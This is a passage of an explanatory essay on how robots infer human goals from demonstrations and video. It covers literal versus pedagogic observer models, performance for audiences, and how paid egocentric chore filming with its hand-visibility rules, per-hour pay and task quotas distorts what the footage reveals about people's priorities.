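Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. The literal robot's probability that the grass is allowed becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. The pedagogic robot's probability becomes zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person is actually literal, zero is much too low. A literal robot watching a teacher makes a milder mistake, since it only learns less than it could.

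Some invented payoffs turn this into a comparison of all four pairs. Let crossing the grass later earn 3 points if it is allowed and lose 1 if it isn't, and let staying on the pavement earn nothing. The literal robot will cross even after seeing someone on the pavement, because a one-third chance of 3 points outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot will cross only if it saw the person on the grass. If the grass is allowed half of the time, the average points are:

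| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The pedagogic robot has both the best result and the worst one. Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds, allowing for ties, in every game where the person and the robot have the same payoff:

pedagogic robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, literal person ≥ pedagogic robot, literal person

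The proof has one step for each inequality. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one because its designer built it to respond as well as possible to such a person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one because they choose their actions to suit that robot. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one because it is the best response to that person. So a robot that treats a literal person as pedagogic can never do better than a robot that treats a pedagogic person as literal.

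The middle step fails for performers. The man on the wall isn't trying to help the observer, and the literal observer's average belief in his true destination was 0.29 when he performed and 0.59 when he simply walked to the café. So the theorem doesn't show that it is safe to take a vlogger literally. But it is a reason to be wary of the more ambitious alternative, assuming that everyone on camera chooses their actions to inform us.

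Milli and Dragan also tested the ordering on the paths from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were showing the task, though this difference could be due to chance. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly, so its failure to do better here must come from how real people teach.

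Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were demonstrating it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. The unexplained swerves in the first grid experiment are a small example of this kind of departure.

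A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behavior predicted the demonstrators' moves much better than either model alone, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring the rule. Milli and Dragan show with a small constructed example that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring goals. In the example, the robot starts by treating two goals as equally likely, although one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model of behavior happens to cancel that error. A model that better predicts what people do in videos may therefore not be better for inferring what they want.

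### What the audience rewards

Milli and Dragan model a teacher using the same form that described the filmed bed, a sum of private value and audience payoff. The private value is the teacher's own points. The audience payoff is the increase in the observer's belief in the true rule, and a weight, κ, measures how much the teacher cares about it. The mathematical descriptions of a teacher and a performer differ only in what counts as the audience payoff.

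The best path for a teacher depends on the goal being shown. The side path is the best way to show that one is going to the café and the worst way to show that one is going to the boathouse, so teachers with different goals behave more differently than they would alone, which makes their behavior better evidence of what they want. The man on the wall gets the same reward from his viewers wherever he is going. When viewers reward something other than showing the goal, as his do, people with different goals behave more alike, and their goals are harder to infer.

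That rule should also require that the person being watched benefits when the audience learns the truth. The hospital auditors wanted to know how often staff cleaned their hands, but their presence still distorted the answer. Someone who wants to mislead can apply the showing formula to a goal they don't have. With α = 1, if the man wants the café but uses the formula to suggest the boathouse, the observer's average belief that he wants the café falls from 0.59 to 0.38. A vlogger who wants to seem disciplined has the same kind of motive when she films herself getting up at seven.

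The man on the wall did more damage than the deliberate deceiver, at 0.29 compared with 0.38, though he wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The result depends on the invented numbers, but it shows that a strong reward for something irrelevant can be worse than a moderate attempt to deceive.

### Tutorials

A tutorial maker has both kinds of reason to act for an audience. She wants beginners to be able to follow, and she wants people to click on the video, watch to the end and perhaps buy the sponsor's pan. In the park example, we can mix the two by letting a person show the way most of the time and take the wall for the viewers in a share m of the videos:

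average belief = 0.62 × (1 − m) + 0.29 × m

This equals the 0.59 of ordinary behavior when m is about 0.09, so a halfhearted teacher who performs in one video out of eleven is no more informative than someone who never thought about an audience. A teacher who averages 0.80 by always taking the side path when not performing can perform in about 41% of the videos before losing the advantage over ordinary behavior. How hard someone tries to teach therefore matters as much as whether they also perform.

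Tutorials should be most useful as evidence of movements and immediate goals. *Communication in Action* gives the example of someone demonstrating a can opener, who might exaggerate the squeeze that punctures the lid and the turn that cuts it, although neither exaggeration opens the can faster. Exaggerating the squeeze still draws attention to a movement that helps open the can, whereas exaggerated facial expressions can be poor training data for emotion recognition programs.

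Viewers also read more into behavior that someone has deliberately shown them. Ho and colleagues apply their model to an experiment by Király and colleagues in which infants watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with her head. When the adult first called the infant's name and made eye contact, infants were more likely to copy the head movement if her hands were free than if she was holding a blanket around herself. Without those signals, there was no such difference. Under the model, the difference arises because an adult who could have used her hands, but deliberately showed an infant something else, probably had a reason.

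That inference is sensible if the adult is an honest teacher. But a cook who greets viewers, looks into the lens and tosses a pancake behind her back gives the same signals, and the toss has nothing to do with making pancakes. A program that treated every such video as teaching would be especially likely to conclude that the toss was essential. Milli and Dragan's result suggests the more cautious approach of taking the tutorial literally and benefiting from whatever teaching it contains, as the standard learner did on the tile grid.

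Good teaching also depends on who is learning. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies learners with their own preferences and limits, such as a vegetarian watching someone roast a chicken. In its main example, collecting a star is worth 1.0 and collecting a plus sign 0.9, but the learner must avoid certain squares. The expert's best demonstration is to go to the nearest star and stay there. A learner that can't do this imitates it as closely as its limits allow, and earns less reward than it would have from a demonstration designed around those limits.

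A tutorial maker chooses a method for the beginners she imagines, who have hands, a home stove and limited patience. The best lesson for them may be one that a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't follow. Tschiatschek and colleagues note that without some feedback, a teacher who doesn't know the learner's limits generally can't do better than ignore those limits, and a recorded video can't respond to a robot's failed attempts. The spoken part of the lesson may be even less useful to a robot that senses the kitchen differently from the teacher. *Show or Tell?* (2020) finds that demonstrations are more robust than explanations when teacher and learner don't perceive the same things.

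Adapting to beginners also makes a tutorial weaker evidence of the teacher's own preferences. A chef who uses a garlic press on camera, because most viewers can't chop quickly, may never use one at home. A plumber may block a drain on purpose to show viewers how to clear it.

### Can a model work out who a video is for?

If teaching and performing have such different effects, it would help to know which one a video shows. People can sometimes tell from movement alone that somebody is addressing an audience. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, argue that we recognize a movement as communication when we can quickly rule out any practical purpose for it. A wave doesn't move any object, for example, and repeating it makes a practical purpose even less likely.

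In one study, participants watched short videos of a woman moving her hands and judged whether somebody else was in the room. Her eyes weren't visible. When she made an ordinary movement, such as wiping her hands, American participants judged in 75% of trials that she was alone. When she made a similar movement in an odd position and repeated it three times, they judged in 95% of trials that someone else was there. Among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, the figures were 68% and 79%.

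Context also affected people's judgments. In another study, people saw a point trace a winding path and rated how likely it was that the path was meant as a message. The average rating was 4.6 out of 7 in an open space, but 3.0 when walls provided a practical reason for the winding path. A program could make similar judgments by estimating how well practical goals explain a movement. Royka and colleagues' model does this, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings.

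The method should work better for teaching than for performing. The loops on the tile grid stand out because they are repetitive and have no practical use. Ho and colleagues found that a model with uncertainty about the demonstrator's intentions assigned a higher probability of teaching to people who were showing the task. But a woman making her bed for viewers may make it exactly as she would for herself. Every movement would then have a practical purpose, and none would reveal that she wouldn't have started without the camera. Royka and colleagues also acknowledge that their studies treat practical and communicative goals as alternatives, although someone hammering in a nail may also be showing how to use a hammer.

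Recognizing that someone has an audience is different from knowing why they care about it, and people seem to treat these as separate questions. *Virtue Discounting* (Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2023) reports 14 studies with 9,360 participants, who read about a woman doing things such as giving blood or dividing food equally. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated her generosity at 84.2 if she had acted in private and 71.3 if in public. They rated her impartiality at 80.1 and 73.0, respectively.

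The discount came from uncertainty about her motives. When the description stated whether she was acting on principle or for her reputation, whether other people had seen her made no significant difference. Participants also thought that someone acting in public was more likely to want to lead by example, and they gave slightly higher ratings to people they thought had that motive. The difference between wanting to lead by example and wanting a good reputation is close to the difference between a teacher and a performer, and a program that applied one fixed discount to everything on camera would ignore it.

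We can't use the 13-point discount for generosity as a correction, because the woman was hypothetical and had no true level of generosity to compare with the ratings. In two of the experiments, some participants weren't told whether anyone had seen her, and they rated her generosity about as highly as if she had acted in private. Annotators who see a five-second clip of a woman making a bed, without the greeting to her subscribers, might likewise not account for an audience.

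Programs can use titles, speech, editing and the rest of an account as well as movement. Some benchmarks already test whether models can tell what a video is for. A sample question from *MMR-V* (2025) asks for the type of a video in which Lionel Messi and Kobe Bryant appear on an airliner, and the correct answer, out of eleven options, is an advertisement. *VidMsg* (2026) tests whether models can match short clips to the messages they imply. *VideoMind* (2025) supplies 103,000 videos with descriptions of their purpose, but it calls these descriptions speculation based on the content. A model trained on such labels would learn what a video seems to be for, which isn't necessarily what its maker wanted.

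The categories a household robot needs are also harder to recognize than an airline advertisement. *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) notes that most classifiers predict a single label, whereas measuring what a creator does requires several at once. A tutorial can be a lesson for its first four minutes and a sales pitch for the fifth, so labeling each segment would be more useful than labeling the whole video.

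An observer can benefit from considering the audience without being certain about it. In the park example, suppose half the walkers are going somewhere and half are performing for viewers. If an observer knows this and sees a man on the wall, the probability that the man is performing rises from 50% to 76%. The observer then puts the probability that he is heading for the boathouse at 57%, compared with 80% for an observer who ignores that he might be performing. If the man takes the side path instead, the probability that he is heading for the café is still 71%, because performing for viewers gives nobody a reason to go that way.

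This caution makes little difference when nobody is performing. For a man who is just walking to the café, the observer's average belief that the café is his goal drops from 0.59 to 0.58. But the observer needs to know which path viewers like, and an observer who thought viewers preferred the side path would distrust the wrong evidence.

Engagement data could help with that. *A Computational Model of Message Sensation Value in Short Video Multimodal Features* (2026) uses 15,692 short videos from three platforms to predict how viewers respond to features of the picture and sound. A similar model of behavior could estimate how much more attention a video gets when the cook tosses the pancake. A robot's designers could then give less weight to actions that attract a lot of attention. They would need to be careful not to discount actions that viewers like because they are useful, such as showing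 clearly how to hold the knife.

To test this directly, researchers could film the same cooks making the same dish under three sets of instructions: to make lunch, to teach a beginner who will be paid for repeating it correctly, and to win a vote among viewers. They could then measure how well a model distinguishes the three and how much its inferences improve when it does. The cooks would know about the camera even when making lunch, but they would have something to gain from it only when teaching or competing for votes.

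## Workers paid to film chores for robots

Since late 2025, robotics companies have bought large amounts of egocentric video, which workers film with wearable cameras while doing chores or factory work. The audience for the video is a data buyer. The work resembles teaching because a robot will learn from the footage, but the workers seldom find out what the robot learned. Many get a list of filming rules and are paid for clips that follow them.

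The approach is cheap. It needs no robot, only a recording device and someone to wear it for $5 to $20 an hour, according to the news site KQ2. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a platform from the startup Memories.ai that offers gig workers paid recording tasks. The company's network recorded more than a million hours in the platform's first month of testing, about 270 times as much as Ego4D contains. Rest of World reports that the Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years, partly from a "data collection neighborhood" in the city of Suqian, where residents film their own housework.

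Some people wear the cameras without having signed up to do so. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons into plastic wrapping for $90 a month in Karur, in southern India, had been wearing cameras on and off at her employer's request. The reporter for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) then told her that the footage would train robots to do her job. Elsewhere in Karur, the data company Objectways has fitted out one floor as a three-bedroom house, where a woman films herself chopping onions in a fake kitchen. Young men with head cameras hold robot-like claws and screw the lids of dozens of different bottles off and on, repeating the process about 100 times.

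### What gets a clip accepted

The most common rule is to keep both hands in view, because a robot can't learn a grip the camera didn't record. Luel, a gig platform, pays $6.60 for an hour of video and requires hands to be visible 95% of the time, according to an extract on Longreads. A journalist submitted five minutes of scrubbing plates and loading a dishwasher, and Luel rejected the clip because the hands were visible in only 83% of the sampled frames. *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money* adds that Luel later accepted the clip, since it met every other requirement, and paid 55 cents.

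MIT Technology Review describes a medical student in Nigeria, called Zeus, who works under such a rule. After a long day at the hospital, he turns on a ring light, straps his phone to his forehead, raises his hands in front of him and puts a sheet on his bed. He moves slowly and carefully to keep his hands in the frame.

Zeus has to keep both hands in the picture, and this changes how he moves because his forehead camera points wherever his face does. *HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people normally look ahead to the next object before their hands get there. A worker following the rule has to look back at his hands, hold them higher and avoid reaching to the side. Zeus still makes the bed, but a robot that copied him would do it more slowly than he does off camera. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), a report from Chennai, mentions equipment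 that blares an alert when it can't detect hands.

Payment by the hour of video also favors a slow pace, because workers lose no pay by washing fewer plates in that hour. If a clip filmed at normal speed passes 60% of the time and a slow one 95%, an hour of video at Luel's rate earns an average of $3.96 at normal speed and $6.27 at the slow speed.

One advertisement for remote contributors tries to prevent this by asking for a natural pace and telling them to film "work you were going to do anyway". But it also lists hands being out of frame as the most common reason for rejection. A reviewer can count the frames without hands, but can't easily tell whether someone would have fixed a door at that speed, or at all, without the money. So when the requirements conflict, contributors have good reason to put keeping their hands in view first.

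The same advertisement requires active work for more than 90% of each clip, and waiting, watching and standing idle don't count. Suppose a woman takes 20 minutes to mend a chair. She spends 12 of them gluing and screwing, and 8 hesitating, answering her son and deciding whether the leg is straight enough. With 12 minutes of work, the clip has to be shorter than:

12 / 0.9 ≈ 13.3 minutes

She therefore has to cut at least 6.7 of the other 8 minutes. She can plan the repair beforehand and tell her son to wait. Verghese and Atkeson warn that hesitations and interruptions distort reward models that measure progress by elapsed time, so these changes make the clip better training material for such a model. They also make it worse evidence of her priorities, because stopping to answer her son was the only sign that he mattered more to her than the chair.

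Clips must also last at least five minutes and show one continuous take. Making a bed takes perhaps two minutes, so a contributor has to stretch the job or add other chores. If a reviewer rejects the clip, the contributor may have to film it again. By then the bed is made, so she would have to unmake it first, and the accepted clip would show a staged, practiced second attempt.

Buyers disagree about repetition. The advertisement rules out clips that repeat one action for a long stretch and caps the hours of the same task in the same setting, so a worker moves on to new chores sooner than she otherwise would. Objectways asks for about 100 repeats, so a worker opens bottles many more times than she would if she just wanted a drink.

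A buyer could avoid many of these distortions by letting people film freely and trimming the footage afterwards. Trimming doesn't change how people move, as announcing a rule in advance does. *HubEgo-100K* uses software to cut long stretches without hands and keep only those in which a contributor's hands perform the named task. But a buyer that pays by the hour can end up paying mostly for footage it discards. *Ego Guidance* (2026) kept only the parts of Ego4D with a steady camera and a visible hand, which left 975 of 3,976 hours.

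### The assigned task and the worker's own objective

Kirubakaran is assigned to pack aprons, but her own goal is probably to keep a job that has helped her and her husband raise two sons. "I only know how to do this job," she told NPR. A program built on the assumption that her behavior serves her own goals would infer that she likes aprons to be wrapped in plastic.

Since nobody explained the camera to her, she could reasonably have thought that her manager wanted to check her work. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many Indian factory workers who wear cameras fear surveillance. Workers with that fear may work faster or more neatly than usual, much as hospital staff wash their hands more when an auditor is there. The equipment could also slow workers down. Rest of World quotes a data supplier in southern China who has met factory owners worried about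 this.

Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in Shandong province, has a different reason to work. She films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour, and told Rest of World that her apartment is now spotless from the repeated cleaning. This pay rate changes when it makes sense to stop. Someone cleaning a table should continue as long as:

value of another minute of wiping > value of a minute of free time − pay per minute

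Suppose the first minute of wiping is worth 16 cents to her and each later minute is worth half as much as the one before, so the next four are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 cents. A minute of free time is worth 6 cents to her. Without pay, she stops after two minutes, because the third is worth only 4 cents. At $3 an hour she earns 5 cents a minute, so she keeps wiping as long as the next minute is worth more than 1 cent to her, and she stops after four minutes. An observer who knew what her time was worth but overlooked the pay would conclude that the fourth minute of wiping was worth at least 6 cents to her, when it was worth only 2.

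The buyer can correct for the worker's pay more easily than a viewer can correct for a vlogger's sponsors, because the buyer knows the wage. Subtracting the 5 cents shows that the fourth minute was worth at least 1 cent, but this reveals little about how clean the worker likes her table.

Pay distorts a worker's choice between chores and rest, but not always her choice among chores. If wiping the table and folding shirts earn the same, pay gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. However, if she films for six hours a day, she may run out of dirty tables and creased shirts, and then her choice among chores also depends on what she can still plausibly film.

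### What each setting can teach

Egocentric footage now comes from three main settings, and they support different conclusions.

| | Real work with a camera | Chores on request | Unscripted home recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Apron packing in Karur | Onion chopping in the model house | Epic-Kitchens, much of Ego4D |
| Technique | Practiced movements with real materials | Usable, but slow and arranged for the camera | Natural, but hands are often out of view |
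| Task goal | Clear, and set by the employer | Known, because the buyer named it | The person's own, but a model has to infer it |
| Priorities | Mostly the employer's | Almost no evidence | Some evidence, if the recording is long enough |

Kirubakaran has packed goods for ten years, and her employer has to ship what she packs, so her balance between speed and neatness is realistic, though it reflects what the factory will accept. A robot that will work in the same factory should learn that balance. A household robot would learn from her how to slide cloth into plastic, but not how tidy a family wants its linen cupboard.

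In the model house, somebody asked for chopped onions, so a program doesn't need to infer the goal. The footage can't show whether the woman would have cooked that day or chopped the onions so finely for her own dinner.

The Epic-Kitchens volunteers chose what to cook and earned nothing by wiping the counter for another minute, so their decision to stop is much better evidence of how clean they wanted it than a paid worker's, though they also knew they were being filmed. Ego4D is more mixed because its participants included bakers, carpenters and mechanics. They recorded about 3.9 hours each on average, while contributors to *HubEgo-100K* averaged 50 minutes, which is rarely enough to show which of two chores somebody chooses when there is time for only one.

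### The case for learning only skills

Many people in the industry would answer that a robot doesn't need to know why Gao cleans, because its owner will supply the goal by asking for a clean table. Prathosh A.P., a professor at the Indian Institute of Science, compared today's AI systems to brains without a body and told NPR that they now need motor skills.

Videos of people doing a single task can teach a robot to do it. In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 30 minutes of human video per task, without any recordings of robots. The robots succeeded in an average of 92.5% of attempts across four real-world tasks, 41 percentage points more than when trained on the same amount of time spent operating a robot by remote control. This result did not depend on whether the people in the videos wanted the tasks done.

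It is less clear that more footage will produce a robot that can work anywhere. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea is "not super-crazy" but "very unproven".

Wu and colleagues object that pictures paired with movements leave too much out. When a robot trained on them fails, its developers can't tell whether it aimed at the wrong object or used the wrong force. *HumanCOIN* therefore adds estimates of where people look to its 12,500 hours of video, and includes measurements of muscle activity for 2,500 of those hours and brain activity for 500. The researchers say these signals reflect "intent", by which they mean things like which object a person will reach for next and how hard they expect to grip it. Such signals could help a robot lift a cup, but they don't show whether the person lifted it because they wanted coffee or because they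 were earning $3 an hour.

### Scripted and natural footage compared

If robots need to learn only skills, scripted footage might be as good as natural footage, or better, because it shows the right task without distractions. Evidence from several recent studies so far supports using a mixture of the two.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 539 hours of unscripted footage for *EgoWild2Dex*, showing people doing their ordinary tasks in homes, shops, factories and pharmacies. They compared it with EgoDex, a dataset of assigned tabletop tasks. A model trained on the unscripted footage predicted movements more accurately in testing (it had a lower evaluation loss), although EgoDex had 1.76 times as many episodes. They credit the greater variety of places, objects, viewpoints and styles. Since all of these differed at once, the comparison can't show how much the lack of a script contributed.

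They also tested a robot on cutting the tape on a box, opening it and taking out a bouquet. Every version's training ended with 100 robot demonstrations. Some versions also used the unscripted footage, a much smaller collection of task-specific material, or both. The task-specific material included people opening boxes in a recreated layout, demonstrations with sensor gloves, and the robot demonstrations.

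| Earlier training | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Unscripted footage | 2 |
| Task-specific material | 4 |
| Both | 7 |

The task-specific material was less than 2% as long as the unscripted footage but helped more on its own. With ten attempts per version, the difference between two and four successes could easily be due to chance, but the improvement from none to seven is much harder to explain by chance.

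Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *In-N-On*, recommend a similar mixture, with varied footage to train a general model and then footage of the exact task to refine it. However, they count EgoDex as "in-the-wild" footage, while Lin and colleagues contrast it with such footage. Results for "natural" video therefore depend on how each study defines it.

A press release from the robotics company Spirit AI, *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source*, reports a more direct comparison, in which a model first trained on varied, unscripted recordings learned new tasks faster than one trained on the same amount of scripted data. Variety could again be the reason. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the range of tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations of each. *HubEgo-100K* cites an earlier study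 in which the benefit of more demonstrations leveled off at about 50 for each combination of place and object. If that holds for bottle tops, many of the 100 repeats in Karur add little unless the workers keep changing the bottle or the room.

*Ego Guidance* reports that adding natural footage, in this case raw Ego4D video, to a robot's training also made it perform worse than training on robot data alone. Adding only the quarter of the video with a steady camera and visible hands improved performance. The differences were just one or two percentage points, but they support the buyers' insistence on visible hands.

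These studies measure prediction errors, learning speed and success at assigned tasks. None of them tests whether natural footage teaches a robot better priorities. The training also often leaves out the relevant behavior. The raw recordings in *EgoWild2Dex* include people switching tasks, making mistakes and checking their work, but Lin and colleagues trained the model on selected clips of hands handling objects. Step counts are hard to interpret too. Wu and colleagues found an average of 11.0 steps per unscripted episode and about 8 per scripted one, but they had cut the unscripted episodes out of long recordings, so the script wasn't the only difference.

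### When the robot has to choose

The argument that robots need only skills works well for an instruction like "wipe the table". But if a family asks the robot to tidy up while they go out for an hour, it also has to decide which chores to do, how carefully to do them and when to stop.

Paid footage is a poor guide to which chores matter most to people, because buyers decide how much of each they want. *HubEgo-100K* contains 45 hours of home pool cleaning, 4.1 hours of bed making and 0.8 hours of feeding pets. The dataset's creators deliberately adjusted the mix of tasks, and warn that it doesn't reflect how often people do them. The advertisement for remote contributors excludes cooking and laundry because earlier collections already have so much of both, which means a chore can be missing from its footage because people do it often.

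Care is partly a skill that footage can teach. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy of Objectways told NPR that a robot trained on the steel plates common in India could crush a ceramic one, which is one reason the company also pays Americans to film their housework. But Zeus moved his bed sheet slowly only to keep his hands in the frame, and a robot that took slow movement as a sign of care would treat the sheet as fragile. The muscle sensors in *HumanCOIN* could help, because they give some indication of how hard a person grips, whatever the pace. A family may also want the robot to spend ten minutes on a grandmother's teapot and ten seconds on a plastic cup, but the robot can't learn from the footage which objects the family thinks are worth the extra time.

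When to stop is the hardest of the three to learn from paid video. Gao's pay gives her a reason to continue after the table is clean, and a robot that imitated her could do the same without inferring anything about her wishes. The same recording shows both the skill and the stopping point, so a developer who wants only the skill has to set the stopping point separately.

Footage also lacks many of the interruptions that should make a robot stop. For good privacy reasons, *HubEgo-100K* removes children, other people's faces and any task that involves caring for another person, and the advertisement tells contributors to keep children out of the picture. A robot trained on such video would have no examples of someone putting down a mop because a baby was crying. A developer can write a rule for that case, but rules are harder to write for ordinary trade-offs, such as whether to finish the dishes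 or start on the hallway before guests arrive. A robot would do better to ask the family about those.

Developers who want evidence of such trade-offs could pay people by the day with no quota of chores, which would remove the incentive to wipe a table that is already clean. Chinese companies that recruit people to record movements for robots offer around 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. If developers also accepted pauses and unfinished jobs, a week of recordings from one household could show which chores people do first and which they put off.
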